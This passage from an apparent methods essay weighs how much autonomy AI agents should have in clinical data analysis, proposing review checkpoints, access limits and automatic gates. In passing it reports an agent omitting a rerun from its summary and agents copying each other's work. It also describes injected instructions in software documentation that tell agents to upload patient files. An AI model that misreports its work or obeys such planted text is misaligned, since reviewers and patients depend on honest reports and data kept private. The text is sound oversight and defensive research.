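Finally, the team needs to know how reliable the agent is at that step. A general benchmark score is a poor guide, since the models behind NeuroAgent were much better at writing preprocessing scripts than at merging data. Small tests are also weak evidence, because an agent that makes no errors in *n* cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Thirty perfect cases are compatible with an error rate of 10 per cent, and it takes 300 to bring the limit down to 1 per cent.

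A team could collect such cases through what Poursoltan and colleagues call silent deployment, in which the system runs alongside normal work but nobody acts on its output. For example, an agent could define the cohort for each of the group's next 50 studies while people do the same independently. When the two disagree, someone has to find out which was right, because the people may have made the mistake.

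A rough calculation shows how several of these criteria work together. Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets a decision wrong, *u* the chance that nobody would notice later, *r* the chance that a reviewer would catch the error beforehand, and *L* the loss if it stays in. Then:

expected benefit of review = *p* × *u* × *r* × *L*

Suppose an agent gets a cohort rule wrong 5 per cent of the time, 80 per cent of these errors would go unnoticed without review, a reviewer catches half of those, and each undetected error leads to 500 hours of rework. (All figures here are invented.) Review then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 500 = 10 hours, which easily justifies an hour of checking. For the layout of a plot, the corresponding figures might be 20 per cent, 10 per cent, 90 per cent and one hour, so review would save about a minute.

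The formula is limited because research groups rarely know *p* or *r*, and nobody can express a patient's liver failure in hours of rework. But it shows that a reviewer who cannot recognise the error adds nothing, however serious the error is. In that case the team needs an automatic test, or should take the decision away from the agent.

### Three tiers of risk

In January 2026 researchers, regulators, companies and patient-facing organisations met to discuss AI in late-stage trials and in studies of drugs already on the market. The Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development*, the brief from that meeting, sorts uses of AI into three tiers:

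- Low risk covers drafting and summarising documents and routing work, for which light checks are enough.
- Intermediate risk covers uses that inform a trial's operations or analyses. These need focused validation of the elements critical to the trial's quality.
- High risk covers uses that directly affect the determination of endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures), causal inference or decisions that reach patients. These need rigorous analytic and clinical validation.

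According to the brief, failing to separate these tiers leads to excessive validation, delays and prolonged pilot projects, particularly for low-risk tools. The brief treats human oversight as necessary but considers it unfeasible for people to review every output at scale. Its alternatives include sending people only risky or uncertain cases and using supervisory AI agents to monitor the main agents. It also calls for research on supervisory agents, which can add complexity and fragility.

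It makes more sense to assign tiers to tasks than to whole products, because a single analysis agent can do work that belongs in all three. It might summarise the protocol, look for implausible laboratory values, and then choose the covariates for the main comparison of treatments. If a team puts the whole agent in the high tier because of the covariates, the team repeats the excessive validation described in the brief. Putting the agent in the low tier because most of its work is clerical leaves the main result without adequate oversight.

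### The case for wide autonomy

The simplest argument for wide autonomy is that people are slow and expensive. The Duke Clinical Research Institute says that rising costs and a limited workforce strain late-stage research, and that data from wearable sensors are growing beyond what people can review. The agent in *Agentic AI for Clinical Outcomes Research* saved most of the time that conventional programming took, and its estimates broadly agreed with published ones, including the differences by age and sex.

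Those who favor narrow autonomy can reply that this analysis kept its human checks. The result shows that a few well-placed approvals need not cancel the gain in speed, at least for a fairly simple estimate.

Another argument for autonomy is that people leave most of the available data unexplored. In *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?*, Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2026) observe that cohorts and datasets have grown enormously, but modifiable causes of disease remain hard to find. Much of epidemiology uses existing data, so an agent can do a lot of it without a laboratory. Bann and colleagues show that agents can already design and carry out such analyses, though the quality varies.

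More exploration also produces more false leads. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 possible causes of a disease, of which 50 are real. If its tests detect 80 per cent of the real causes and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others, it will report 40 real causes and about 48 false ones. This is an excellent result for a laboratory that can follow up all 88 candidates, because the share of real causes has risen from 5 per cent to about 45. But a journal reader who takes the list as established will be wrong about more than half of it. Wide autonomy in exploration therefore depends on having the capacity to test the candidates it produces.

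Advocates of wide autonomy can also point out that human analysts don't set a high standard. The published Moorfields analysis had faults of its own, and *From study design to executable code* notes that independent teams may implement the same study design differently. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted measures of hospital quality from records. When the AI and the human reviewers disagreed, the humans were wrong in nearly half of the cases. If the system needs human approval, a reviewer could therefore overrule a correct decision.

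Human analysts tend to make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model often make the same one. If 50 hospitals employ 50 analysts, a misunderstanding about missing values might affect three of their studies. If all 50 use the same agent, it might affect every study, and the agreement between hospitals would look like replication. But once someone finds an agent's recurring error, the developer can correct it everywhere.

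### The case for narrow autonomy

Most arguments for narrow autonomy start from the loss of independent review when one agent does the whole analysis. In a traditional team, the person who interprets the results may notice that the person who prepared the data used the wrong genome. Ang and colleagues also warn that an agent can drift from the original question to an easier one, or lose track of an important detail, such as the samples being paired.

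Defenders of wide autonomy can reply that independent scrutiny doesn't require a person at every step. Fixed automatic tests can catch some errors, such as a missing donor or an incompatible genome, without the risk of fatigue. Ang and colleagues themselves accept that an approval step may need simplifying if it takes much time and finds nothing important. A reviewer who has to approve 60 trivial decisions may also give too little attention to an important one that follows.

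The argument for narrow limits on autonomy is stronger in confirmatory research, because an agent that changes its method after seeing the outcome makes the p-value unreliable, even if every change improves the method.

In a randomised trial, a team could fix the agent in advance instead of the analysis. They would specify the agent, its version and its instructions, let it search freely, and then rerun it from scratch on 19 copies of the data with the treatment labels shuffled. If the drug does nothing, the real data are just one of 20 equivalent datasets, so the chance that they give the strongest result is 1 in 20. Counting the result as significant only if it is the strongest of the 20 is therefore a valid test at the 5 per cent level, however much the agent searched.

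However, the method tests only whether the drug has an effect on any column the agent can see. A drug that causes nausea but doesn't lower blood sugar could make the agent behave differently on the real data, so the guarantee would no longer hold for blood sugar alone. The test also doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and it lets the agent choose the estimand after the fact. The reply therefore weakens the claim that adaptive analysis can never be confirmatory, but a trial would usually still need an analysis with a fixed question, such as how much a drug lowers HbA1c.

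### Do stronger models need fewer limits?

Stronger models should need fewer of the limits that exist only because models make mistakes. If the error rate for the invented cohort rule fell from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the expected time saved by review would fall from ten hours to one, about as long as the review takes. A team could then reasonably check a sample of cohort rules rather than all of them. Compatibility checks, routine filters and code repairs will probably also need less review as models improve.

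Two things could offset this gain. If an agent makes a tenth as many errors per analysis but runs ten times as many analyses, the number of errors stays the same. And the errors that remain may be the hardest to spot, because better models will probably get rid of the crude ones first. (That is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured it for clinical analyses.)

Progress also depends on how easily people can verify the output. *AutoResearch AI* finds that automation has advanced faster in computational and formal sciences, where a computer can rerun and check the work, than in medicine, where evidence is mixed, experiments take time and someone is accountable for the consequences. Clinical data analysis falls in between, because a computer can quickly confirm that a table contains data on 5,978 eyes but not that an adjusted hazard ratio equals the true effect of better starting vision.

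Other limits on the system's autonomy have little to do with its competence. In the diabetes trial, people have to choose whether they care about the effect with or without rescue medication, and a stronger model cannot discover the answer for them. Even excellent statisticians accept being bound by statistical analysis plans, because knowing the results can influence anyone's choices. The false positives in the experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues showed that recent models can be influenced too.

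Better models therefore justify giving the system more autonomy in exploratory and technical work, but they are a much weaker reason to let it change a prespecified confirmatory analysis.

### Eleven decisions in two kinds of study

The table below applies the five criteria to common decisions. It draws on the arguments and evidence above, but no study has tested these assignments as a set. "System alone" assumes that the agent works on a copy and keeps every version it tried.

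| Decision | Exploratory study | Confirmatory trial | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a file path or misspelt command | System alone | System alone | The calculation stays the same. |
| Outlier rule | System alone | Fixed in the plan | An exploratory study can show results with and without outliers. In a trial, dropping a few patients could create an effect. |
| Genome build | System proposes, person approves | Fixed in the plan | A wrong build affects every later step, and approval takes a minute. |
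| Cohort boundary | System proposes, person approves | Fixed in the plan | It determines which patients the result applies to, and errors are hard to see later. |
| Outcome and estimand | System proposes, person approves | Fixed in the plan | They define the question, which is a matter of judgement. |
| Covariates | System proposes, person approves | Fixed in the plan | The right choice depends on what causes what, which the data alone may not show. |
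| Imputation | System alone | Fixed in the plan | Comparing several methods is cheap in exploration. In a trial, the method can change the treatment effect. |
| Batch correction | System proposes, person approves | Fixed in the plan | It can create or erase group differences, and the corrected table won't show it. |
| Primary model | System alone | Fixed in the plan | An exploratory study can report several models, but a trial needs one main result. |
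| Replacement for a model that won't fit | System alone | System proposes, person approves | Plans cannot foresee every failure. |
| Wording of the conclusions | System proposes, person approves | System proposes, person approves | Correct numbers can still lead to a slanted verdict. |

Some of the exploratory assignments are debatable. Imputation should move to "person approves" if missing values are related to the diagnosis, as they were for the tau scans in the NeuroAgent study. The agent could have more autonomy over covariates when the aim is only to predict an outcome, because their causal roles matter less and a held-out test will show whether it chose well.

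The trial column limits when the agent can make choices more than it limits what the agent can do. Before anyone sees the outcomes, an agent can draft the plan, simulate how different models perform with missing data, and list how each model might fail. A good plan also includes a replacement for any model that won't fit. If something unforeseen still requires a change, the person who approves it should not yet know which patients received the drug. Trial statisticians already make such decisions in a *blind review* of the data, before they learn who received which treatment.

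Confirmatory studies of existing hospital records are more difficult because the outcomes are already in the database when the team writes its plan. Withholding the outcomes from the agent until the plan is final is safer than instructing it not to look at them.

### What the agent can reach

An agent can fail to follow an instruction, but access rights can enforce the same limit. If the Moorfields agent had worked from a file without the injection count column, it could not have put that forbidden variable into its model. Similarly, a team can make its raw data read-only to protect them even if the agent misunderstands a request to "clean up the folder".

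The usual principle is *least privilege*, giving a system only the access its current task needs. For records, that might be 12 columns instead of 300, without names or exact dates of birth, and only for patients whose consent covers the study. Data resources also differ in their logins and access tiers, as Li and colleagues note, so permission to use one genomic archive does not imply permission to use another. Ang and colleagues list several technical controls, including isolated computing environments, lists of permitted commands, read-only storage and separate credentials. They want papers to report each of these, because readers learn very little from a general statement that a system is "secure".

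Network access requires more thought. Without it, an agent cannot install a missing package or look up the current version of a database, and may rely on outdated knowledge. But access also lets the agent send data out and read text that someone else wrote. Ang and colleagues warn that software repositories and metadata may contain instructions that an agent will follow. For example, an installation guide might tell AI systems to upload their input files for "debugging".

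Patient data can be stolen this way only if the agent can read the data, receive text from outside and send something out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. One practical arrangement uses two separate environments. In the first, the agent has internet access but no patient data, and it collects software and documentation. After a person or a fixed check approves these files, they are moved to the second environment, where the agent has the patient data but no network connection.

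The language model is often an outside service. When an agent prints 20 rows of a table to see what the columns contain, those rows become part of the text it sends to the company that runs the model. A research group therefore needs an agreement that covers this transfer, or a model that runs on its own computers, like those tested in *Agentic coding without the cloud*. Local models send less data to outside companies, but Ang and colleagues caution that they don't automatically restrict which files the agent can open or make the installed software safe.

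Agents' access to each other's work should also be limited, since some of Gao and Xiao's agents copied each other when they could. A group that runs several agents to see whether they agree should give each its own folder and no memory of earlier runs. Ang and colleagues add that stored memory can carry outdated references and assumptions from one project into the next.

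## Where should the checkpoints sit, and what should each one test?

A *checkpoint* is a point at which the analysis stops until a named person, or a fixed automatic test, approves it. Checkpoints work best just before a choice becomes hard to see or hard to undo. A wrong cohort shows up in a table of counts but can be invisible in a hazard ratio, and people who have seen a trial's results can't be blinded to them again. The seven checkpoints below follow the order of the work. They borrow heavily from safeguards used in clinical trials for decades, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence with an analysis agent.

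### What trials already do

*Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, the 1998 guideline known as ICH E9, asks trial teams to describe the main features of the analysis in the protocol, before the trial starts. The team can write the detailed statistical analysis plan later, but must finalise it before learning who received which treatment, and must record when each of these happened. Only analyses foreseen in the protocol or its amendments count as confirmatory.

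ICH E9 also leaves room for second thoughts. During a *blind review*, after the last patient's last measurement, statisticians examine the data without the treatment codes. They may decide which patients to exclude, define outliers, transform a skewed variable or add a covariate that recent research has shown to matter. They can still make bad decisions, but they can hardly favour the drug if they don't know who took it. (The protection isn't perfect. If a drug works dramatically, the pooled results may form two separate humps, and side effects can also give the treatment away.)

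Many trials also use *independent double programming*. Two programmers write the same analysis from one specification, without seeing each other's code, then compare their results number by number and trace every difference to its cause. This catches coding errors, such as a wrong inequality, but not mistakes in the specification, since both programmers follow it.

Two runs of the same agent are a poor substitute for two programmers. Of the 36 possible pairs of Moorfields runs in which the agent wrote its own plan, 21 agree on the wrong cohort, 14 disagree and only one agrees on the right cohort. Giving the agents different roles doesn't solve this, since Ang and colleagues point out that a planner and an evaluator may share a model family, training data and assumptions from the prompt. At least one of the two programmers should therefore be a person or, failing that, the two should be different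 models.

### The plan, before anyone sees the outcomes

At the first checkpoint, the reviewer sees a one- or two-page plan that gives the estimand, the exclusions, the model's terms and their units, the variables to leave out and why, and what to do if the model won't fit. The plan also needs the rule for turning the estimates into a verdict. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, that rule was often missing when the agent had a hypothesis to favour.

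The plan fails if two competent people could follow it and do different things. A team can test this by giving the plan to two programmers, along with a copy of the data with the outcomes shuffled, and comparing their cohorts and formulas. Any difference points to a gap in the plan, such as an unexplained code for missing income. The agent or the statistician fills the gap, and the reviewer reads the plan again.

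The plan also fails if the data cannot answer the question. Ang and colleagues give missing group labels and a lack of biological replicates as reasons for an agent to stop rather than improvise. People then have to change the question, find more data or settle for describing the data they have.

The agent can draft the whole plan as long as it has no access to the outcome columns. Those columns stay locked until the team has approved the plan and then checked the code.

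### Cohort counts and boundary rules

For the cohort, the reviewer needs a table that shows how many patients there were at the start, how many each exclusion removed and how many remain. For each numerical cutoff, the table should also show how many patients fell exactly on it and whether they were included. A few records from just inside and just outside the boundary help a clinician judge whether the rule makes sense. In a blinded trial, the counts should combine all treatment groups.

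The cohort fails the check if the numbers don't add up, if patients on a boundary are put on the wrong side, or if nobody can explain a count. Some failures are crude enough for a program to catch. In *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agent systems built cohorts from a synthetic hospital database with 1,024 tables. One system, an adapted version of HealthFlow, produced programs that ran in 41 of 48 attempts, but only one attempt gave entirely correct output. In 23 attempts, the program ran but returned an empty cohort when the correct one contained patients.

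A check for empty tables would have stopped those 23. Other errors in the same experiment came from linking records to the wrong patient identities, which is harder to detect because the resulting table may have a plausible number of rows. Someone who knows the hospital's data has to check for those errors.

If the cohort fails, the agent corrects the rule and the team counts again. Once it passes, the system saves the list of patient identifiers so that a program can compare every later table with the list.

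### Preprocessing and integration without outcome labels

An agent that picks whichever normalisation best separates patients from controls has used the diagnosis to build the data. The reviewer should therefore judge preprocessing by evidence that does not depend on the diagnosis. For a batch correction, the reviewer could check whether repeated measurements of the same sample move closer together. The reviewer also sees how many values each step removed or filled in, how many rows it produced and how many were expected, and which columns it read.

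A table of how many patients and controls are in each batch is useful but requires the diagnoses. A data manager can prepare it without giving the agent the diagnosis labels. The table shows how far the groups overlap with the batches, but not which genes differ between patients and controls.

Preprocessing fails its checkpoint if a step used the diagnosis before the data were split, or if replacing the measurements with random numbers still produces differences between the groups. In either case, the agent has to rebuild the table from the raw data.

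Rebuilding cannot help if every patient was in one batch and every control in another. Ang and colleagues describe an invented case with this design, in which an agent reports a disease-specific type of immune cell. They argue that the agent should drop the claim and report that the design cannot separate disease from batch, rather than keep trying other clustering settings until the disease-related cells look clearer. It may still describe the cells.

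### The model formula, line by line

The reviewer of the formula sees the planned model in one column and the model the code fitted in another. A program should fill in the second column from the fitted model, because the agent's summary may describe what it intended to do rather than what it did. The comparison covers every covariate, its unit, whether the code treats it as a number or as a set of categories, and how the model handles related observations, such as two eyes of one patient.

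Any unmatched entry is a failure, even if the estimate looks right. The agent then corrects the code, and the reviewer repeats the comparison. If someone thinks the code is better than the plan, the plan has to change first, and someone who has not seen the results has to approve the change.

This check can happen before any real result exists. Trial programmers often develop their code with dummy treatment codes, and an agent can do the same with shuffled outcomes.

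### Diagnostics

Diagnostics show whether the model converged, whether a few patients drive the estimate, and whether assumptions such as constant hazard ratios hold. Ang and colleagues want teams to set numerical criteria for such checks before they interpret the result. In a trial, statisticians can run many of these checks on the pooled data, but a few, such as testing whether the drug's effect stays constant over time, have to wait for the treatment codes.

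If the model misses a criterion, it fails and the planned fallback replaces it. If the plan has no fallback, the agent proposes one, and a person decides whether to use it without knowing how it would change the main estimate. Results that look too good should also stop the analysis.

### One opening of the sealed data

In a prediction study, the sealed data are the patients held back for the final test. In a trial, the treatment codes play a similar role. Before anyone opens the data, the reviewer sees a hash of the frozen code, which changes if anyone edits even one character, a check that no patient is in both the development and the test data, and a log showing that nobody has opened the sealed data. If any of these is wrong, the data stay closed until someone has explained why. If someone has already opened the data, the team needs other test patients.

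If 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent and an agent tries each on the same 200 test patients, the best score will average about 76 per cent by chance alone. This assumes that the versions make unrelated mistakes. Similar models tend to fail on the same patients, so the inflation would usually be smaller. If the agent can open the test data only once, to score one version, it can't choose the highest of several scores.

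The result then stands, whatever it is. If the team later finds a genuine bug, it should fix the bug and report the results from before and after the fix. If the agent uses the score to improve its model, the test patients become development data, and the improved model needs to be tested on new patients.

### Interpretation

At the last checkpoint, a reviewer should read the tables and write down a conclusion before reading the agent's. The reviewer then compares the two conclusions, with each of the agent's claims set beside its estimate, unit, confidence interval and the plan's rule for reaching a verdict. Failures include a reversed sign, a causal verb in a study that can only show association, and a hazard ratio of 1.075 reported without stating that it is per letter.

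Ang and colleagues warn that one paragraph can move from an observed association to a possible mechanism and then to what it means for patients, although each step needs different evidence. A failure at one step therefore doesn't have to invalidate the whole report. They propose that an analysis may pass, go back for revision or more evidence, or continue with a weaker claim. For instance, researchers can report an association within one cohort, but should not call it a "biomarker" until they confirm it in other patients.

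### What an approval should contain

A button marked "approve" leaves open what the reviewer looked at and agreed to. Ang and colleagues propose that a human approval gate should identify five things, which an invented example from the diabetes trial can illustrate:

- **Decision:** whether to exclude 12 patients whose first HbA1c reading came after their first dose.
- **Responsible reviewer:** the trial statistician, by name, who does not have the treatment codes.
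- **Evidence:** the plan's definition of a baseline reading, the dates for all 12 patients, and the cohort counts with and without them.
- **Conditions:** exclude them if the plan requires a reading before the first dose and no other laboratory has one.
- **Override:** the chief investigator later restores two patients after finding earlier readings, and gives the date and reason.

It helps to write the conditions before the reviewer sees the evidence, because a reviewer who has already decided can easily invent a standard that fits the decision.

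### When an automatic repair must stop

Agents repair their code constantly, and stopping for approval every time would waste much of the time they save. A simple rule is that a repair needs the same approval as the choice it changes. The agent can correct a file path by itself, but if a person approved a quality threshold, a person must also approve loosening it.

Ang and colleagues would repeat the relevant check after any important change to the data, reference resources, methods or model, and when the agent changes its interpretation or the strength of its claim. Routine operations can continue within conditions people have already approved.

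The agent should not decide for itself which kind of repair it has made. A program can compare the patient list, thresholds, software versions and model formula before and after the repair. If they all match, the analysis continues. If anything differs, the program stops the analysis and shows a reviewer both versions. In the Moorfields run that crashed because of how vision was coded, this comparison would have revealed the rerun that the agent left out of its summary.

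Revisions that people request need checking too. In the VirtualTrialHarness experiments, Li and colleagues gave the agent one clarification per task, such as which treatment records to use, and let it revise its work. Before the revision, 173 of 192 attempts were fully correct, and afterwards 181 were. The revision fixed all 19 faulty attempts but introduced errors into 11 that had been correct, so a team that rechecked only the earlier failures would have missed every remaining error.

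### Why code and logs make poor review material

A reviewer could in principle find most of these problems in the code and logs. *More Than "Means to an End"* (Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictitious clinician who asks an agent to find out why some cancer patients respond badly to treatment. He gets an impressive model and hundreds of lines of code but cannot tell whether the agent answered his question or a slightly different one. The paper also cites a study in which scientists who programmed with language models mostly checked the code by running it and looking at the output. These checks failed to catch errors with scientific consequences, and some of the scientists did not try to understand the code at all.

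Code mixes the few lines that matter with many that don't. "Greater than" and "greater than or equal to" differ by one character, in a script that may also contain 200 lines of plotting commands. Logs have the same problem, because they list the computer's steps in sequence without marking which ones required judgement.

Sivaraman and colleagues instead recommend *intermediate artifacts*, representations of the system's analytical choices designed for people to review and change. A good one is short, makes sense without technical training and shows a judgement that an expert in the subject can assess. The cohort table and the two-column formula comparison above are examples.

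HACHI is a system that helps predict traumatic brain injury in children from clinical notes. It turns the notes into plain questions, such as whether the patient has recently had surgery, and builds a simple model from the answers. When the team working on HACHI reviewed the questions, it noticed that "brain bleed" had a large weight in the model. That information became available only after the diagnostic test the model was meant to predict, so the team removed the contaminated cases and started again.

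Shuffling the diagnoses would not have exposed this leak. It breaks the link between "brain bleed" and the diagnosis, so accuracy falls to chance, as it would for a sound model. Exposing the leak took people who knew when doctors learn about a brain bleed.

In later rounds, the team found that some questions reflected a doctor's writing style rather than the patient's condition, and that the model's AUC was 0.93 at one hospital campus and 0.71 at another. Each round took one to two hours. The developers were reporting on their own system and had no comparison group that reviewed only code. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is hard to measure.

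A readable format may also help the agent. In the same group's work on Tempo, which extracts data from health records, language models were 2.5 times as likely to write a correct query in a short, readable language as in SQL, the standard database language.

### Automatic gates in ProCARE

Some checks don't need a person. ProCARE, which Fan and colleagues built for studies of hospital records, runs fixed tests when the research question becomes a specification, when the specification becomes code, and when the results become a report.

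The first step is a *data profile*, in which ordinary programs record each column's type, range and missing values, and how the tables link together. The programs also check proposed medical meanings against standard vocabularies. If a column's meaning remains unclear, the agent can count its missing values but cannot use it as an outcome without recording an assumption. In the liver-cancer data used for testing, one date-of-death column is 99.5 per cent empty, so the profile marks it as unfit for the main survival analysis.

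A language model then fills in a *typed study specification*, a form with fixed fields for the design, the unit of analysis, the start date, the role of each variable, the method and the kinds of claim allowed. In an example about recurrence after liver surgery, follow-up starts at the operation and ends at the first recorded recurrence, or at the last visit if there is none. The form permits descriptions and cautious associations, but no causal claims. A program checks the form against the profile before the model may write any code.

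The code then has to pass three gates:

- The *schema gate* checks that every table, column and link exists in the profile.
- The *method gate* compares the cohort filters, dates, covariates and statistical choices with the specification.
- The *artifact gate* checks that the code ran and produced all the required tables and figures.

After a failure, the agent receives the broken rule, the code responsible and a list of permitted repairs. Some of these repairs go further than the rule above allows. In one example, a recurrence is dated before the surgery, and the agent may filter out such records or report a limitation. Filtering could change which patients or events the analysis counts, so a person should approve it first.

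Finally, ProCARE includes a factual claim in the report only if the claim has an *evidence certificate*, which links it to a result, the code that produced the result, the relevant parts of the specification and profile, and any assumptions. The specification must also permit the kind of wording the claim uses. ProCARE deletes claims that fail or rewrites them as limitations. For example, the liver-cancer data had no valid detailed records of adverse events, so a report could mention that gap but could not describe the events.

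Fan and colleagues tested the system on data from 1,295 patients at one medical centre. Their example profile lists 1,294, and a cohort checkpoint should get someone to explain differences like this. The 36 tasks were 12 research questions, each at three levels of detail. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Tasks with code that ran | Claims traceable to evidence | Unsupported claims |
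|---|---|---|---|
| ProCARE | 33 of 36 | 90% | 6% |
| Codex | 32 of 36 | 69% | 14% |
| Claude Code | 31 of 36 | 66% | 16% |

ProCARE's code ran about as often as that of the two general coding agents, but its reports contained far fewer unsupported claims. The certificates seem to explain most of that advantage. Without them, ProCARE's code ran just as often, but 26 per cent of its claims were unsupported, a higher share than for either coding agent. Even with the certificates, roughly one unsupported claim remained in every two or three reports, with a typical report making about six factual claims.

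The comparison may favour ProCARE, because the scoring relies partly on constraints from the same data profile that guides ProCARE. Fan and colleagues reduced this problem by reconstructing the evidence links for every system afterwards, but they accept that some of it remains. On 18 further tasks with public data, ProCARE still had fewer unsupported claims than Claude Code, although its code ran only about 60 per cent of the time.

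Three clinicians and two specialists in statistics or data also reviewed the outputs without knowing which system had produced them. The automated scores ranked the outputs much as these experts did, with correlations of 0.82 for the study specification, 0.75 for the figures, 0.74 for the code (which only the two specialists rated) and 0.71 for the scientific language. But these correlations don't cover the share of unsupported claims, where ProCARE's advantage is most interesting.

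The gates cannot test whether a specification is sensible. Fan and colleagues write that a successful run does not establish adequate control of confounding, causal validity or the best clinical choice. If the specification for the Moorfields study had mistakenly listed the injection count as a covariate, the method gate would have required the analysis to adjust for it.

### Local knowledge in VirtualTrialHarness

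VirtualTrialHarness, developed at the Mayo Clinic, also carries approved decisions from one stage to the next. Investigators can inspect the cohort, including how many patients each exclusion removed from each treatment group, before they confirm it and analyze outcomes.

Its main addition is a library of local procedures, such as how to link patient records or whether to date a treatment from the prescription or from the first dose. Li and colleagues compared two ways of giving an agent the same library, using three complex synthetic databases. The agent produced a completely correct cohort package in 95.1 per cent of attempts when the system selected procedures for the current stage, and in 60.4 per cent when the agent had to rely on an ordinary text search. Without the library, it never succeeded. These results support giving agents guidance selected for the current stage, but they don't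 measure how much the investigators' review adds, because the feedback in the experiment was scripted.

### Three Moorfields errors at the checkpoints

In a new study, nobody would already know that the correct number of eyes was 5,978, so a checkpoint has to catch errors without a published answer to compare against.

The reviewer at the cohort checkpoint should catch the 184 missing eyes, because the plan includes eyes that fall exactly on a cutoff and the code leaves them out. If the plan doesn't settle which side of the cutoff they belong on, it should already have failed the first checkpoint. Later checks would probably miss the error because it hardly changed the main results.

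The injection count would pass the cohort and preprocessing checks, since the column is real and its values may all be correct. The formula comparison would catch it because the code has a term that the plan explicitly excludes. This comparison is the only dependable way to catch it, because half of the affected hazard ratios looked right.

The preprocessing checkpoint should catch the third error, in which the agent split the follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The plan has to define what starts a new row, so that a short separate program can calculate the expected number of rows. If the error got through, someone checking the diagnostics might find the concordance of 0.867 suspicious, but only if they had an idea of what value to expect.

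Checkpoints are easier to design for known errors, so this exercise doesn't show how well they would work against new ones.

### Do fixed plans prevent useful adaptation?

Critics can reasonably object that this discards the main advantage of an agent, which is its ability to adapt as it works. GenoMAS did better when its agents could revise, skip or repeat steps than when they had to follow a fixed order. If an agent finds halfway through that one hospital recorded a blood test in different units, it should be able to act on that.

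The checkpoints allow this kind of adaptation. The agent can correct the units, propose new exclusions or replace a model while the outcomes are still hidden, much as statisticians do in a blind review. A plan can also contain branches, such as using three covariates instead of eight if fewer than 50 patients have the event. In trials with adaptive designs, the team can even change the number of patients or drop a treatment while the trial is running, according to rules it set in advance.

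With an existing cohort, the team can let the agent freely explore data from half of the patients, write a plan based on what it finds, and test that plan on the other half. However, testing on half of the patients makes confidence intervals about 41 per cent wider than testing on all of them.

Even after the opening, the agent may try something new if the report keeps the planned result and labels the new one exploratory. This is frustrating when the plan was poor. For example, the published Moorfields models assumed constant hazard ratios, but several were not constant. An agent that discovered this after seeing the results would still have to report the flawed model alongside a better one. Reporting both lets readers judge how much the change matters. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the agent chose the better model for its assumptions or for its p-value.

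## Can reviewers recognise a bad or selectively chosen analysis?

Human oversight depends on the reviewer's judgement, and people often judge worse when a machine has already given them an answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. A statistician might approve a bad exclusion because the agent's reason sounds sensible, or fail to ask about missing data because the agent's report doesn't mention them.

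### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports the best recent experiment, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. It measured automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT-4o for diagnosis. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. One group received error-free recommendations, while the researchers inserted errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

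*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

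These averages cover all six cases, although only three came with wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap between them averaged about 28 points on the affected cases. The trial had no group without AI, so this gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

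A 2026 trial tested a remedy with 72 physicians trained in AI, and three of the six recommendations again contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this extra information raised scores by 7.6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could be small.

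### How far this applies to statistical review

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent trial with statisticians reviewing an agent's analysis. There is reason to expect them to do better, because a statistician may have days and can rerun the code, whereas the physicians had about 12 minutes per case.

Physicians' tendency to defer to an AI's diagnosis probably carries over to statistical reviewers, but the size of the effect may differ. A physician can read the patient's symptoms separately from the diagnosis, while a statistical reviewer often sees only what the agent produced. Errors were also unusually common in the experiments with physicians, and a reviewer who has approved 50 correct cohorts in a row has less reason to check the next one closely.

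Rosbach and colleagues studied a task a little closer to research measurement. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate in view. The experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when these erred in the same direction as their own initial estimates. A statistician who already expects a drug to work might likewise be less critical of an agent's analysis that favours the drug.

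### How people check an AI's analysis

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professionals at a large software company check work by an AI assistant. Eight of the ten main tasks contained errors. In one, the question was how many items bought in November were later returned, and the assistant counted the units returned instead of the distinct products.

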